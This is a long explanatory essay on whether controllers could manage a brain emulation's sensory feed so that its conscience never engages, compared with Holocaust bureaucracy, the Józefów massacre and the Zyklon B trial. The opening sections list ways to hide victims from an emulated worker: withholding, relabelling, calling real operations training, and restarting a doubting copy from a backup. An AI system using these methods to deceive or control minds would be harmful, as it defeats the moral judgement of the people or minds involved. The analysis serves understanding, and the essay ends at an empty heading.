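# Controlling What an Emulated Mind Perceives: Could Its Conscience Be Kept from Engaging?

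## An emulated mind and the people who supply its senses

A brain emulation, also called a whole brain emulation, an upload or an "em", is a software copy of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. No human emulation exists, and nobody is close to making one. An emulation would have no eyes or ears of its own. It would know the world only through its sensory feed, the stream of sights, sounds, text and other input that its controller (whoever runs the hardware) chose to supply.

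People sometimes decline, stop or obstruct a task because they judge it wrong, and such refusal has long limited what those who give orders can do. A government that wants to clear a square by force needs soldiers who will shoot and officers who will pass on the command. Emulations copied from decent people seem likely to refuse such work too, provided they notice what is wrong with it, but a controller could arrange what they notice. Could a controller hide the victims so well that the emulations never see a reason to refuse?

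In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tries to work out what a society of emulations would look like, assuming among other things that an employer could train one emulation for a job and then copy it a million times. A feed that fooled one emulation would presumably fool its copies too, whereas a million human employees would be harder to deceive because they go home in the evening and talk. Equally, evidence that made one copy suspicious would make the others suspicious if they all received it. Hanson also expects short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", to do most of the work. An employer would create a spur at the start of the working day and end or retire it by the close, and many of its tasks would take about an hour of its own experienced time, which leaves it little time to become suspicious.

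### What an emulation copies

"Emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original system when it gets the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever happens inside it. An emulation gives those outputs by running the same internal chain of causes, at a chosen level of biological detail, so it behaves like the original "for the same underlying reasons".

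A language model trained on somebody's diary can write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up something plausible. A true emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

In an interview in Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares an emulated mind to old software that somebody wants to keep using on a newer machine. A programmer could study what the software does, infer its inner workings and rebuild it from scratch. Alternatively, the programmer could write an emulator, which imitates the old machine so closely that the original software runs unchanged, and nobody needs to understand the software itself.

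People would expect an emulation to inherit the original person's conscience. A diary could teach a model little about how its writer would respond to a request to help with something terrible, because most people rarely face one. An emulation would respond with the original person's memories, habits and loyalties, so it should retain whatever would have made that person balk, as well as whatever would have made them go along.

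A controller might prefer to edit out an emulation's conscience. Hanson assumes that this would be hard, because brains will remain so poorly understood that nobody could usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. If that assumption is right, it would be easier to control what the emulation perceives, because the controller wouldn't need to locate the conscience in the emulated brain. A controller could also copy only people who never refuse anything, so hiding information matters only when an emulation would refuse if it knew what it was doing.

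The first emulations may not inherit any particular person's conscience. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects builders to pool data from many brains, because no single brain will yield enough. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the first emulations would then be generic and would not preserve anyone's personality. They might still have ordinary human moral reactions, but nobody knows what sort of character, if any, the pooled data would produce.

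### Where the technology stands

Building an emulation takes recordings of a brain's activity, a map of its wiring and a computer model that fits both. All three exist only in part, and mostly for very small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues found that, as of 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons simultaneously while distinguishing each one. The nearest attempts covered about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The largest piece of human brain tissue that researchers had mapped down to the synapses, the junctions between neurons, was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of a brain. It held roughly 16,000 identified cells, of which people had fully checked 104.

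Work on the fruit fly is much further along. In 2024, a consortium published the wiring map, or connectome, of an adult female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. A map of a male's brain and central nervous system followed on September 3, 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date, and Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* puts it at over 166,000 neurons. Programmers soon had virtual flies playing Doom and Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music.

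In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on one song, failed on others and made little use of what it saw.

In November 2026, researchers including Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented more careful work, a model fly, at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in Washington. According to a Chinese news report, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), the team had connected each of the 96 muscles in the fly's legs to the motor neurons that contract it. They had also connected thousands of bristles and other receptors that send signals to the brain. When the researchers prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running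 down from the brain produced activity like that in living flies making similar movements.

Lifelike movement is weak evidence that an emulation accurately copies a brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to the body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The result walked like a real fly, though no such animal could exist. They conclude that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity". Mistaking one for the other would be worse with a human emulation. A copy could chat, joke and do its job just as the original did and still lack whatever would have made the original refuse, and its makers might not find out until a situation arose in which it should have refused.

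At human scale there are only feasibility exercises. In 2024 a group at Fudan University used 14,000 graphics processors to run a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. The model simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of normal speed, and the group had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. Schons guesses that the first convincing human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and require tens of billions of dollars, but he allows that he could be 20 to 50 years too early. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on five years of data that scientists have yet to collect. The plan's feasibility is in doubt. Even if the twin matched recorded brain activity, it would be a simulation rather than an emulation unless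 it also reproduced the causes of that activity.

Some philosophers doubt that emulation will work at all. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, points out that a wiring map leaves out the brain's chemistry. Serotonin, dopamine and many other substances change how neurons behave, and a drug can sedate or calm someone without changing any connections. Desire and motivation seem to depend on such substances, so a copy of the wiring alone might want nothing and have no conscience to get around. Emulation researchers accept part of this. Schons lists hormones and other chemical signalling among the things that any viable emulation must include, and adds that no existing model has everything on his list. Researchers still disagree about how much detail is necessary. If an emulation must include individual molecules, Mandelbaum thinks the project is out of reach for a very long time. He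 also takes seriously, without endorsing it, the theory that only biological tissue can be conscious.

On one point, though, the sceptic makes the controller's position look stronger. Mandelbaum writes that, compared with copying a whole brain, giving the copy perceptual inputs, motor outputs and some objects to interact with would be "a small roadblock at most", so anyone able to build an emulation could also build an environment for it.

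### How input reaches an emulation

The virtual fly that the company Eon Systems showed in March 2026 is a crude thing, but it makes the mechanism easy to see. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop with four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and the program switches on the sensory neurons that would respond to it in a real fly.
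2. A model of about 140,000 neurons works out how the activity spreads through the brain.
3. The program reads a small number of neurons that lead from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into commands such as "turn" or "groom".
4. The virtual body moves, which changes what it touches and tastes, and the new sensations go back into the brain.

The program exchanges signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. At one point in the video, the program activates the touch neurons of the fly's antennae, and the fly stops to clean its antennae, though there is no dust on them. The banana slices the fly walks towards are there for the human audience, and the brain model receives only a taste signal.

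The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, objects in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the walking and grooming are ready-made routines in the body model, which the brain model merely triggers. It adds that the virtual world may be so simple that only one action is ever right. These are good reasons to doubt that the demonstration tells us much about fly brains, but they don't change the fact that a programmer controlled the input by picking which neurons to switch on and when.

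A human emulation would need the same loop with far richer signals. The controller would compute and deliver the signals that a pair of eyes, two ears, a nose and a skin would have sent to the brain. It would then use the brain's signals to the arms, legs and tongue to move a virtual body, steer a real machine or put words on a screen. The loop would work even if the scene didn't exist. Hanson notes that an emulation need get none of the clues that tell a person in a virtual reality headset that the scene is false. The controller could also bypass the eyes and send lines and areas directly to the neurons that would have received them, rather than sending points of light for the brain to assemble. That would take less computation and leave the emulation with less raw detail to examine.

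Hanson says that simulating a place an emulation could not tell from a real one, even on careful inspection, may take many times as much computing power as the emulation itself. But he notes that people today are comfortable and fairly productive in video games that need vastly less computing power than an emulation would, so a world that takes little computation is good enough for nearly everything an emulation would do at work or at leisure.

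The second point matters more for a controller with something to hide. It could put the worker in a plain virtual office and leave out the victims, rather than simulate a whole city. Hanson expects most emulations to work in such offices anyway, and office workers don't expect to see the people whose files they handle. The simulation would become expensive only if the worker grew suspicious and started testing whether the surroundings were real.

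Other people are harder to fake than furniture. Hanson thought that intelligent invented characters would usually cost too much, since a character that can converse well seems to need a mind of its own. But language models can already imitate a good deal of human conversation, including voices, as Schons observes. An invented colleague on the phone would presumably cost far less than Hanson supposed.

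Physical work limits the controller in a different way. An emulation that runs a crane or repairs a pipeline could see its surroundings through a layer of labels and graphics, much as a pilot does with a head-up display. The layer must not hide or misrepresent anything the job depends on, or the crane could drop its load. How much the emulation can learn from this accurate part of the feed will vary from job to job. It could learn more if an outsider helped to inspect its feed, as some safeguards would require.

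### Three ways to hide a victim

The simplest method is to withhold information about the victim or the consequence from the worker. Suppose the controller gives an emulated accountant a list of account numbers to close, and each account pays for one family's food. Every figure on the accountant's screen is correct, but no document in the virtual office mentions families or food.

Relabelling keeps the victim in view but under a false or softened description. For example, a controller might give an emulated translator a set of private letters marked "fraud inquiry". The letters were actually written by members of a banned political party, and the police will use the translations to find the writers. The translator reads the victims' own words but believes they are evidence in a fraud case. This is riskier for the controller than withholding the letters, since one may contain a line that no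 fraudster would write, but the translator can't do the job without seeing them.

Declaring a scene unreal goes further, because the controller can leave all of it unaltered. For example, the controller could tell an emulated drone pilot that a real flight is a training exercise. The pilot would see everything as it really is, including the people on the road, but believe that none of it matters.

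A human pilot might find that story hard to believe. An emulation would have better reason to accept it, because much of its life would take place in invented surroundings. Its controllers might also stage scenes to see how it behaves, such as the loyalty tests that the researcher Carl Shulman has discussed. Hanson expects emulations in unusual circumstances to suspect that they are in a simulation, and thinks the suspicion would make them especially loyal and reliable. It could just as well make them careless with other people's lives, because an emulation that thinks those people are probably not real has lost the main reason not to harm them. The possibility of being tested would give it a motive to behave well only if it cared about the result.

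### What refusal may depend on

To refuse a task as wrong, a worker presumably has to believe certain things about it. The five facts below are this reference's own working list, not one taken from the literature, and the cases may show that it needs correction.

1. A real person is affected.
2. The effect is serious harm.
3. One's own work contributes to it.
4. The harm is wrongful or unauthorised.
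5. Refusing is possible and would matter.

The drone pilot lacks the first fact, and the other four depend on it. The translator knows that real people wrote the letters and may guess that they will suffer for it, but believes the police action is lawful, and so lacks the fourth fact. The accountant could be missing any of the first three. Some people will refuse without knowing all five facts, out of general unease or because nobody will answer their questions, while others could know all five and still carry on.

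A controller need not lie to an emulation about the fifth fact, because it could truthfully tell a reluctant worker that another copy will do the job instead. Hanson reckons that emulations could afford to save a backup of themselves at least every five minutes of experienced time. A controller that held the backups could restart the worker from a moment before the doubts began, whereas a human who walks out at least leaves the job vacant.

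All five are things to know, and knowing that someone is being harmed differs from seeing or hearing it. A clerk who reads that two hundred people died knows about the deaths but has seen only a number. The drone pilot watches people fall without knowing that anyone is hurt. A controller would have almost complete power over what an emulation perceives but less over what it knows, because the emulation arrives with an adult's memories and schooling and can reason from the quantities and deadlines in its work and from the questions that get no answer.

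How much a controller must do therefore depends on what moves people to refuse. If people refuse only when they see or hear a victim, keeping the victim out of the emulation's sight and hearing may be enough, and the controller hardly has to lie. If knowing about the victim is enough to make them refuse, the controller has to stop an intelligent adult from drawing the obvious conclusion for as long as the job lasts.

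## German officials and the language of resettlement, 1941–1945

Nazi Germany and its helpers murdered about six million Jews. Most of the people whose work made this possible killed nobody themselves. They drew up timetables, typed lists, seized property or sold supplies, and in their letters they wrote of "resettlement" and "special treatment". Other men shot people at close range in forests. If seeing a victim is what makes people refuse, we would expect the shooters to have refused and those working at desks to have complied, however much they knew.

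### Timetables and group fares

The Reich Security Main Office, the SS headquarters for police and intelligence, directed the deportations. The Transport Ministry organised the train schedules, and the Foreign Office negotiated with Germany's allies about handing over their Jews, as the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Railways and the Holocaust* describes. This system carried more than half of all the victims to their deaths, according to Yad Vashem's *Deportation of the Jews during the Holocaust*.

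*Co o Zagładzie wiedział Adolf Gerteis, prezes Kolei Wschodniej?* (Przegiętka, 2024) takes its fares from the work of Raul Hilberg, the first historian to study what the railways contributed to the Holocaust. The railway charged the third-class rate of 4 pfennigs per person per kilometre, although most prisoners travelled in cattle wagons. Children under ten went for half price, children under four went free, and large groups got a discount. Officials counted the people on every train because they needed the number for the bill.

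An interview passage from Claude Lanzmann's documentary *Shoah* (1985), reprinted in Facing History & Ourselves' *The "Special Trains"*, gives more detail on the billing. The group fare applied to 400 people or more. The SS paid a one-way fare for each prisoner and a return fare for each guard. An official travel agency handled some of the accounts by the same procedure it used to send holidaymakers to resorts.

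No clerk in this chain had to see a prisoner, but a clerk who worked out such a bill was charging for children too young to work, on a train from which only the guards would return. The trains were also packed more tightly than anyone who wanted labourers would have packed them. A train of about 50 goods wagons usually carried close to 5,000 people to the death camps in occupied Poland, and one that left Kołomyja for Bełżec on September 10, 1942, carried 8,205, more than 160 to a wagon.

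Compartmentalisation means dividing work so that each person knows only what their own part requires. The German offices divided the tasks thoroughly but the knowledge poorly. Walter Stier, the official responsible for the "special trains", told Lanzmann that he knew they went to Treblinka and Auschwitz but not that Treblinka meant extermination. He said he was "strictly a bureaucrat", "glued to" his desk. In the same interview he said that it was best not to mention who was on the trains, "unless you were tired of life". He would have had no reason to be so afraid of talking about it if he had believed he was moving workers to new jobs.

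Adolf Gerteis, who ran the railways in German-occupied central Poland, told a Polish officer after the war that he had not known of the extermination. Przegiętka compared this testimony with the surviving documents and concluded that Gerteis had known far more than he admitted. The Polish crews who drove the trains knew where they were going. One of them, Henryk Gawkowski, sometimes drove into the camp at Treblinka and received vodka as a "bonus". Mierzejewski (2001), in *A Public Enterprise in the Service of Mass Murder*, argues that the national railway as a whole took part knowingly and afterwards spread a myth about itself. None of this proves what any particular clerk knew, but men who faced prosecution had a strong reason to plead ignorance, so their denials are weak evidence.

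### Three uses for a euphemism

The philosopher Hannah Arendt attended the 1961 trial in Jerusalem of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised much of the deportation of Jews. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she reports that strict "language rules" governed all correspondence about the deportations and killings. Officials were to write "final solution", "evacuation" or "special treatment" when they meant killing. For deportation they wrote "resettlement" or "labour in the East", except for deportation to Theresienstadt, a ghetto for privileged Jews, which they called a "change of residence". Plain words such as "liquidation" rarely appeared outside the reports of the mobile shooting squads.

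The language of resettlement was partly meant to deceive the victims and the outside world. The SS told deportees that they were going to labour camps. At Treblinka it built an imitation railway station with ordinary signs and clocks, and Eichmann at first failed to recognise the place. When he showed Red Cross representatives around Theresienstadt, his superiors gave him a "language rule" for the occasion, which was the lie that a typhus epidemic prevented the visitors from going on to the camp at Bergen-Belsen. The better euphemisms were partly true, since the Germans often settled Jews in ghettos for a time and put some of them to work before killing them.

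A euphemism might also keep office staff ignorant. People whom the SS told explicitly about the killing had to swear a special oath, and these "bearers of secrets" could speak plainly only to one another. Arendt thinks they seldom did so at work, and certainly not in front of stenographers and other office staff. A typist who saw one letter about a "resettlement" could have taken it at face value.

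Arendt writes that the killing of the Jews remained officially top secret even after the news had spread through all the Party and State offices, every business connected with slave labour and at least the entire officer corps of the armed forces. By then the official vocabulary hid little. In August 1942 a police sergeant in the Polish village of Łomazy was told by telephone to have his men ready at four the next morning for a Jewish "resettlement". He later testified that he had understood what this meant.

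The remaining use of the language rules was to help people who knew about the killing carry on, and Arendt thought this was their main effect. She writes that the rules left officials aware of what they were doing but served "to prevent them from equating it with their old, 'normal' knowledge of murder". An official who wrote "special treatment" all day could treat it as a category of business with its own forms and deadlines. *Nazi-Deutsch/Nazi German* (Doerr, 2002) traces such binding rules to the regime's early years, when they were used to bring public speech into line with policy. Officials were therefore accustomed to being told which words to use before any of those words concerned murder.

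Eichmann himself knew about the killing. Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the Security Main Office, told him in plain words in 1941 that Hitler had ordered the extermination of the Jews. His superiors then sent him to see it. At Chełmno he watched guards drive naked people into a van, followed it and saw the bodies thrown into a ditch. He refused a doctor's invitation to look into the van through a peephole. He saw a mass grave at Minsk, and told an SS commander in Lwów that the work was turning young men into sadists. He complained that he was not tough enough for such sights and could not sleep.

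Eichmann wanted to stop seeing the killing. At Auschwitz the commandant, a friend, spared him the gruesome parts. He went on filling the trains even though, in Arendt's judgment, he had by then seen just enough to know exactly how the system worked. At his trial he admitted that he could have backed out on some pretext, as others had, but said he had always considered this "inadmissible".

### Bauman on distance, Bandura on conscience

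The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman offered an explanation for men like this in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989). He argued that people feel responsible mainly for those near them, and that a modern organisation puts many steps between an act and the person it hurts. Each official handles one step and judges the work by whether it is accurate and on time. He may know that the victims exist, but he never meets them as people to whom he owes anything, so they become morally invisible. Mass murder on this scale relied on habits that "best grow and thrive in an atmosphere of the office", in Bauman's words as quoted by Facing History & Ourselves.

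Bauman's argument concerns organisations. The psychologist Albert Bandura was more interested in what goes on in the individual, and Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, starts from the observation that people with the same moral standards behave very differently in different circumstances. A conscience has to engage before it can restrain anybody. He lists eight ways in which people keep theirs from engaging:

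- They justify the act by a higher purpose.
- They give it a clean name.
- They compare it with something worse.
- They put the responsibility on whoever gave the order.
- They spread it over everyone who took part.
- They ignore, minimise or distort the consequences.
- They regard the victims as less than human.
- They blame the victims for what is happening to them.

Only ignoring or distorting the consequences depends much on keeping facts out of mind, and even then people often have to look away on purpose. The rest can work on someone who knows exactly what is happening. Bandura describes a prison guard who strapped the condemned person's legs to the chair at 126 executions. The guard said, "I never pulled the trigger," but knew that each person was about to die.

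Experiments give some support to parts of the list. Bandura cites a 1975 study in which people behaved much more cruelly when an assault had a sanitised name than when the experimenters called it aggression. Experiments on obedience have also found that people obey less when they can see and hear the person they are hurting. An undergraduate in a laboratory is in a very different position from a transport official, but both results fit Eichmann rather well.

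### An open secret

It is hard to say how much the German public knew, but the general intention was no secret. In December 1941 the Order Police, Germany's uniformed police, sent its men a circular announcing that the war would end with a "Europe free of Jews". Christopher Browning notes in *Ordinary Men* (excerpted in 2024) that the same message went out widely to the public. Auschwitz stood on a busy railway line. According to a summary of Hilberg's research in The Jewish Press, passengers could see its chimneys, which were visible from 12 miles away at night. Hilberg found that the authorities did not limit the number of participants or keep strict secrecy.

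Senior SS men did not hide the killing from one another. On October 4, 1943, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, addressed 92 of its officers in the town hall at Posen, now Poznań in Poland. A recording survives. In the translation in Jewish Virtual Library's *The "Final Solution"*, he spoke of "the evacuation of the Jews, the extermination of the Jewish people", giving the euphemism and its meaning in the same sentence. He said most of his listeners knew what it was like to see a hundred corpses side by side, or a thousand. In the passage printed in Stephen Hicks' *Heinrich Himmler's speech at Posen* (2015), he told them to speak of it openly among themselves for once but never in public.

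Himmler also complained about ordinary Party members. He said they all supported exterminating the Jews, but each of them had one "decent Jew" who ought to be an exception, and none of those who talked like this had seen the killing. He was hardly a reliable witness to public opinion, but he evidently thought that people found it easy to accept extermination in general and much harder to accept the death of somebody they knew.

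### The men who saw everything

In July 1942 a damaged railway line cut off the death camp at Sobibór. The SS commander in the Lublin district of Poland wanted the killing to resume, so he sent police to do it themselves. In *One Day in Jozefow*, Browning (1991) uses the interrogations of 210 former members of Reserve Police Battalion 101 to reconstruct what followed.

The battalion had almost 500 men. Most came from Hamburg, their average age was 39, and before the draft they had been dockers, drivers, salesmen and clerks. They had grown up before the Nazis came to power and knew other moral standards. At dawn on July 13 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, gathered them outside the village of Józefów. Close to tears, he told them to round up its 1,800 or so Jews, send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else. He reminded them that bombs were falling on women and children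 in Germany. Then he said any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out.

After a pause one man stepped forward. His captain began to shout at him, and Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve more followed. They handed in their rifles and waited for other duties. By evening the rest of the battalion had shot about 1,500 people.

The men who withdrew did so at different points in the day, and had seen very different amounts when they did:

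| When | What they had seen | Who withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| The evening before | Nothing; the officers had heard the plan | One lieutenant, who got an escort job instead |
| Dawn, at Trapp's offer | Nothing; the men had heard the plan | About a dozen of almost 500 |
| After the roundup, before the firing squads began | The victims alive, and the first killings in the village | Several men; a captain turned some down, a sergeant let others go |
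| During the shooting | The killing at arm's length | A larger number, some with permission and some by hiding |

Browning estimates that perhaps 10 percent of the men, and certainly no more than 20 percent, did not become killers. At Józefów, he estimates, 10 to 20 percent of the men in the firing squads evaded the shooting or asked to stop, so at least 80 percent continued to the end.

About one man in forty refused after hearing the task described, and several times as many stopped once the killing began. The difference suggests that perceiving a victim affects people in a way that knowing does not, but the two groups of refusers also faced different choices. At dawn the men had a few moments to decide, without warning, in front of the entire battalion. Later they could speak quietly to a sergeant or stay by the trucks and look busy. Some of the men who quit during the day might have stepped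 out at dawn if they had had an hour to think and nobody watching.

Even decades later, the men who stopped overwhelmingly said they had felt physically sick, and few mentioned a moral or political objection. One could not go on after shooting his first victim, an old woman. Another asked to stop when he found that his second victim was a mother from the German city of Kassel, with her daughter. He had presumably known that morning that he would be shooting mothers, but not that one would be from a city he could place. Some of his comrades had guarded the trains that took Hamburg's Jews east the previous autumn. Now they met Jews from northern Germany in a Polish village and could see what resettlement had meant.

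Fear of punishment explains little. Browning points out that no defendant in hundreds of post-war trials could document a case of anyone being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. The lieutenant who had asked for another job told Trapp that he would take no part in future actions without a direct order. Trapp protected him, and he later returned home to Hamburg and was promoted. One lower-ranking man who had not shot got extra guard duty and no promotion.

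Browning gives more weight to conformity. The battalion had to do the killing whether or not any one man joined in, so a man who stepped out left it to his comrades and implicitly reproached them. Most who refused therefore said they were too weak to kill rather than too good. One policeman who shot as many as twenty people before quitting said he had reasoned that even without him the Jews would not escape their fate. He had, or was in a position to have, four of the five facts on this reference's working list, but he did not believe that his refusal would matter.

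Two of the men who explained their refusal in most detail said they had businesses at home and did not care about a police career. An emulation would have no such independent livelihood unless its controller gave it one.

Seeing victims can also move people to intervene, not only to drop out. Bandura describes Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who flew over the Vietnamese village of My Lai in 1968 while American soldiers were massacring its inhabitants. He landed between the soldiers and the surviving villagers, ordered his gunner to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had about a dozen people flown to safety. The soldiers on the ground could see the same bodies, but Thompson had come from outside and had not taken part in the killing.

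### Moving the killing out of sight

The massacre at Józefów left the battalion drunk, bitter and unwilling to talk. Its superiors responded by changing what the men had to see, rather than by giving them a better cover story. From then on the battalion mostly cleared ghettos and loaded trains for Treblinka, where others did the killing. For mass shootings nearby, the SS usually brought in auxiliaries it had recruited from Soviet prisoners of war to do the worst of it. In one village a few days after Józefów, Trapp rounded up the Jews and then let them go. Browning suspects that Trapp was expecting auxiliaries who never arrived.

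The new arrangement worked. The men still knew that the people on the trains were going to die, and they had often beaten or shot others while filling the wagons. Yet years later they spoke of these deportations with hardly any sense of having taken part. Browning records them telling interrogators, "I was only in the police cordon there". He takes this as stark evidence that a division of labour can weaken people's sense of responsibility.

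Habit must have helped too. The men who had shot all day at Józefów found everything afterwards easier, and some began to volunteer. Nobody can say how they would have behaved if they had started with the deportation trains. Still, it seems clear that moving the killing out of their sight helped them carry on, even though they knew about it.

### What the historians dispute

These writers agree on most of the facts but differ over what made the killing possible. Arendt thought euphemism mattered chiefly because it let informed people avoid thinking of their work as murder. Hilberg and Bauman put more weight on office routine, which would have had much the same effect even if the forms had used franker words. Browning accepts this for the "desk murderers" but says it cannot explain the massacre at Józefów, where the killers were close enough to their victims to get blood on their uniforms.

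Goldhagen, whose book on the killers appeared in 1996, complained that historians had written surprisingly little about them or their motives. He concluded that many had been more than willing because they hated Jews. On that view, the SS hardly needed to hide the victims from them. The sociologist Michael Mann also doubts that the perpetrators were so ordinary. The Wilson Quarterly's *'Ordinary' Mass Murderers?* reports his finding that 38 percent of the men in Battalion 101 belonged to the Nazi Party. Browning's figure for the rank and file is 25 percent.

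Browning leaves open the question of how much hatred mattered. The interrogations cannot settle it, because the interrogators mostly did not ask about antisemitism, and men who might face trial had good reason not to bring it up.

There is less evidence that euphemism kept the staff ignorant than there is for its other two uses. It may have deceived some typists and junior clerks for a while. Deceiving the victims had a more practical purpose, because people who expected a labour camp were easier to put on a train. Arendt's explanation, together with the physical distance that Bauman described and the battalion's commanders arranged, seems the most convincing for the officials and policemen who carried out the programme.

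That is worrying for anyone who hopes an emulation would refuse once it worked out what it was doing. But it may be a poor guide to emulations of people who don't hate the victims. The regime had spent years teaching Germans to despise Jews, and the war made it easy to count them among the enemy. If Goldhagen is right, hatred of Jews had largely silenced these men's consciences before anyone told them to schedule trains or shoot people, and a controller with decent, unprejudiced workers would have more to hide from them.

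## The Zyklon B trial: what a gas supplier knew

A railway clerk who billed the SS for a one-way journey knew that the train carried people, whereas the office staff of Tesch & Stabenow, a pest-control firm in Hamburg, took orders for an insecticide. Zyklon B was prussic acid in an absorbent material, sold in airtight tins. It killed the lice that spread typhus, so armies and camps had good reason to buy it. The SS also used it to murder about a million people.

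In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from the firm for supplying gas used to kill prisoners, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used". The United Nations War Crimes Commission published the official law report, *The Zyklon B Case*, in 1947. Bruno Tesch owned the firm. Karl Weinbacher, his deputy, ran it while Tesch travelled, up to 200 days a year. Joachim Drosihn, a zoologist, was the senior gassing technician. All three said they had thought the gas was for killing vermin.

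### An ordinary product

In *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*, Tesch swore that his firm had the sole right to supply Zyklon B east of the Elbe. Another company made it and sent the tins straight to the customer, so a clerk in Hamburg could process an order for Auschwitz without touching a tin or meeting anyone who had seen one opened.

Hayes estimated in *Degesch and Zyklon B* (2004) that the killing used perhaps 1 percent of the Zyklon B sold during the war. In an earlier lecture, *Profits and Persecution* (1998), he estimated that Degesch, which held the patent, made about 40,000 marks from sales to the death camps at Auschwitz and Majdanek between 1941 and 1944, a sum that would hardly have stood out in anyone's accounts.

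The prosecutor's death figures were much too high. He told the court that the SS had killed six million people in the eastern camps, four and a half million of them with Zyklon B at Auschwitz. Six million is roughly the toll of the whole Holocaust, by every method. Hayes puts the number killed with Zyklon B in all the camps at about 1 million, nearly all of them Jews. About 900,000 of the victims were Jews whom the SS gassed on arrival at Auschwitz-Birkenau, according to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Tesch & Stabenow* (2017).

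This arrangement would have suited a controller who wanted to hide a killing from its workers, because the product was useful, the workers had no contact with the goods, and the customer kept its secrets. The prosecutor admitted that the SS had left Tesch very little direct evidence of what it was doing. Even so, several of the firm's employees said they had found out.

### How the secret may have reached Hamburg

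Anna Uenzelmann, a stenographer, testified that Tesch came back from Berlin in about June 1942 and dictated his trip report to her. Afterwards, she said, he told her that Zyklon B was being used to gas human beings, and he seemed as terrified and shocked as she was.

Emil Sehm, a bookkeeper, said he came across one of Tesch's travel reports in the firm's files that autumn. The report described a meeting at which leading members of the armed forces told Tesch that shooting Jews and burying them was becoming unhygienic, and that they proposed to use prussic acid. When they asked for his opinion, Tesch suggested releasing the gas in a closed room, as was done with vermin, and undertook to train SS men to do it. Sehm wrote down what he had read and took the note with him. He told an old friend, Wilhelm Pook, who advised him to get rid of it, and he burnt it the next day. He reported Tesch to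 the British only after the war.

Erna Biagini, who was in charge of the files, gave a milder account. She said that in about 1942 she had read in a travel report that Zyklon B could kill people as well as vermin. Any chemist could have written that as a safety warning. Tesch suggested that he might have been recording his answer to a pupil's question.

Some of the knowledge could have come from the camps. Drosihn had inspected delousing chambers at Sachsenhausen and Ravensbrück and had been to Neuengamme, though never to Auschwitz. He testified that he had seen things in the camps that were contrary to human dignity and that he had once told Tesch so. Tesch said he had no reason to think anything was wrong there. If Drosihn did tell him, Tesch had less excuse for trusting the SS with poison, although brutality towards prisoners is not evidence of gassing.

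Two other pieces of evidence were weaker. Wilhelm Bahr, a former medical orderly, had attended a course on prussic acid that Tesch taught in 1942, and had gassed 200 Russian prisoners at Neuengamme the same year. But he said Tesch had not taught him how to do that. A former senior official, Dr Diels, swore that Germans generally knew about the gassings by 1943, but defence counsel denied this.

If Sehm was right, Tesch learned the secret because somebody wanted his advice. Weinbacher fairly objected that the SS could have looked up prussic acid in a book, but a customer whose problem isn't in the books would still have to ask an expert. An emulated chemist could fill many orders without learning what they were for, then work it out from a single technical question, so the controller would have to disguise the question as well as the orders.

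### Doubts about the witnesses

The travel report seems to have disappeared. By the time Sehm took British investigators to the office in 1945, an air raid had apparently destroyed the files. Jean-Claude Pressac, who studied the gas chambers in detail, discusses the trial in a 1989 book reproduced in The Holocaust History Project's *Auschwitz*. He did not know whether the prosecution had produced the report, and wrote that if it had not, the trial was a "masquerade". He also wrongly thought that Tesch was condemned on Sehm's word alone, although Uenzelmann and Biagini testified too.

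But the three accounts differed. Biagini had seen nothing about a meeting with the army, and none of the typists who might have typed Sehm's report remembered it. Tesch's lawyer asked why such a careful man would put a state secret in a file the whole office could read. Pook and his wife supported Sehm, but they had talked to him about the events of 1942 between his testimony and theirs. The Judge Advocate, the court's legal adviser, called this "undoubtedly unfortunate".

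The dates are also hard to reconcile. The SS first killed prisoners with Zyklon B at Auschwitz in September 1941, as Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Das Geschäft mit Zyklon B* (2017) notes. The report Sehm found still treated killing people with the gas as a proposal, so either it was about a year old when he found it or it came from officers who didn't know what the SS was already doing. Sehm might also have misremembered the report, since he had burnt his only note.

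Holocaust deniers often write about this trial, but these doubts concern what Tesch knew, not whether the gassings happened. His own lawyer argued that the SS had gassed so many people at Auschwitz that it must have had other suppliers. It seems likely that Tesch knew by the summer of 1942, mainly because Uenzelmann's account does not depend on the missing report. It is much less certain that he suggested the method.

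### What the quantities gave away

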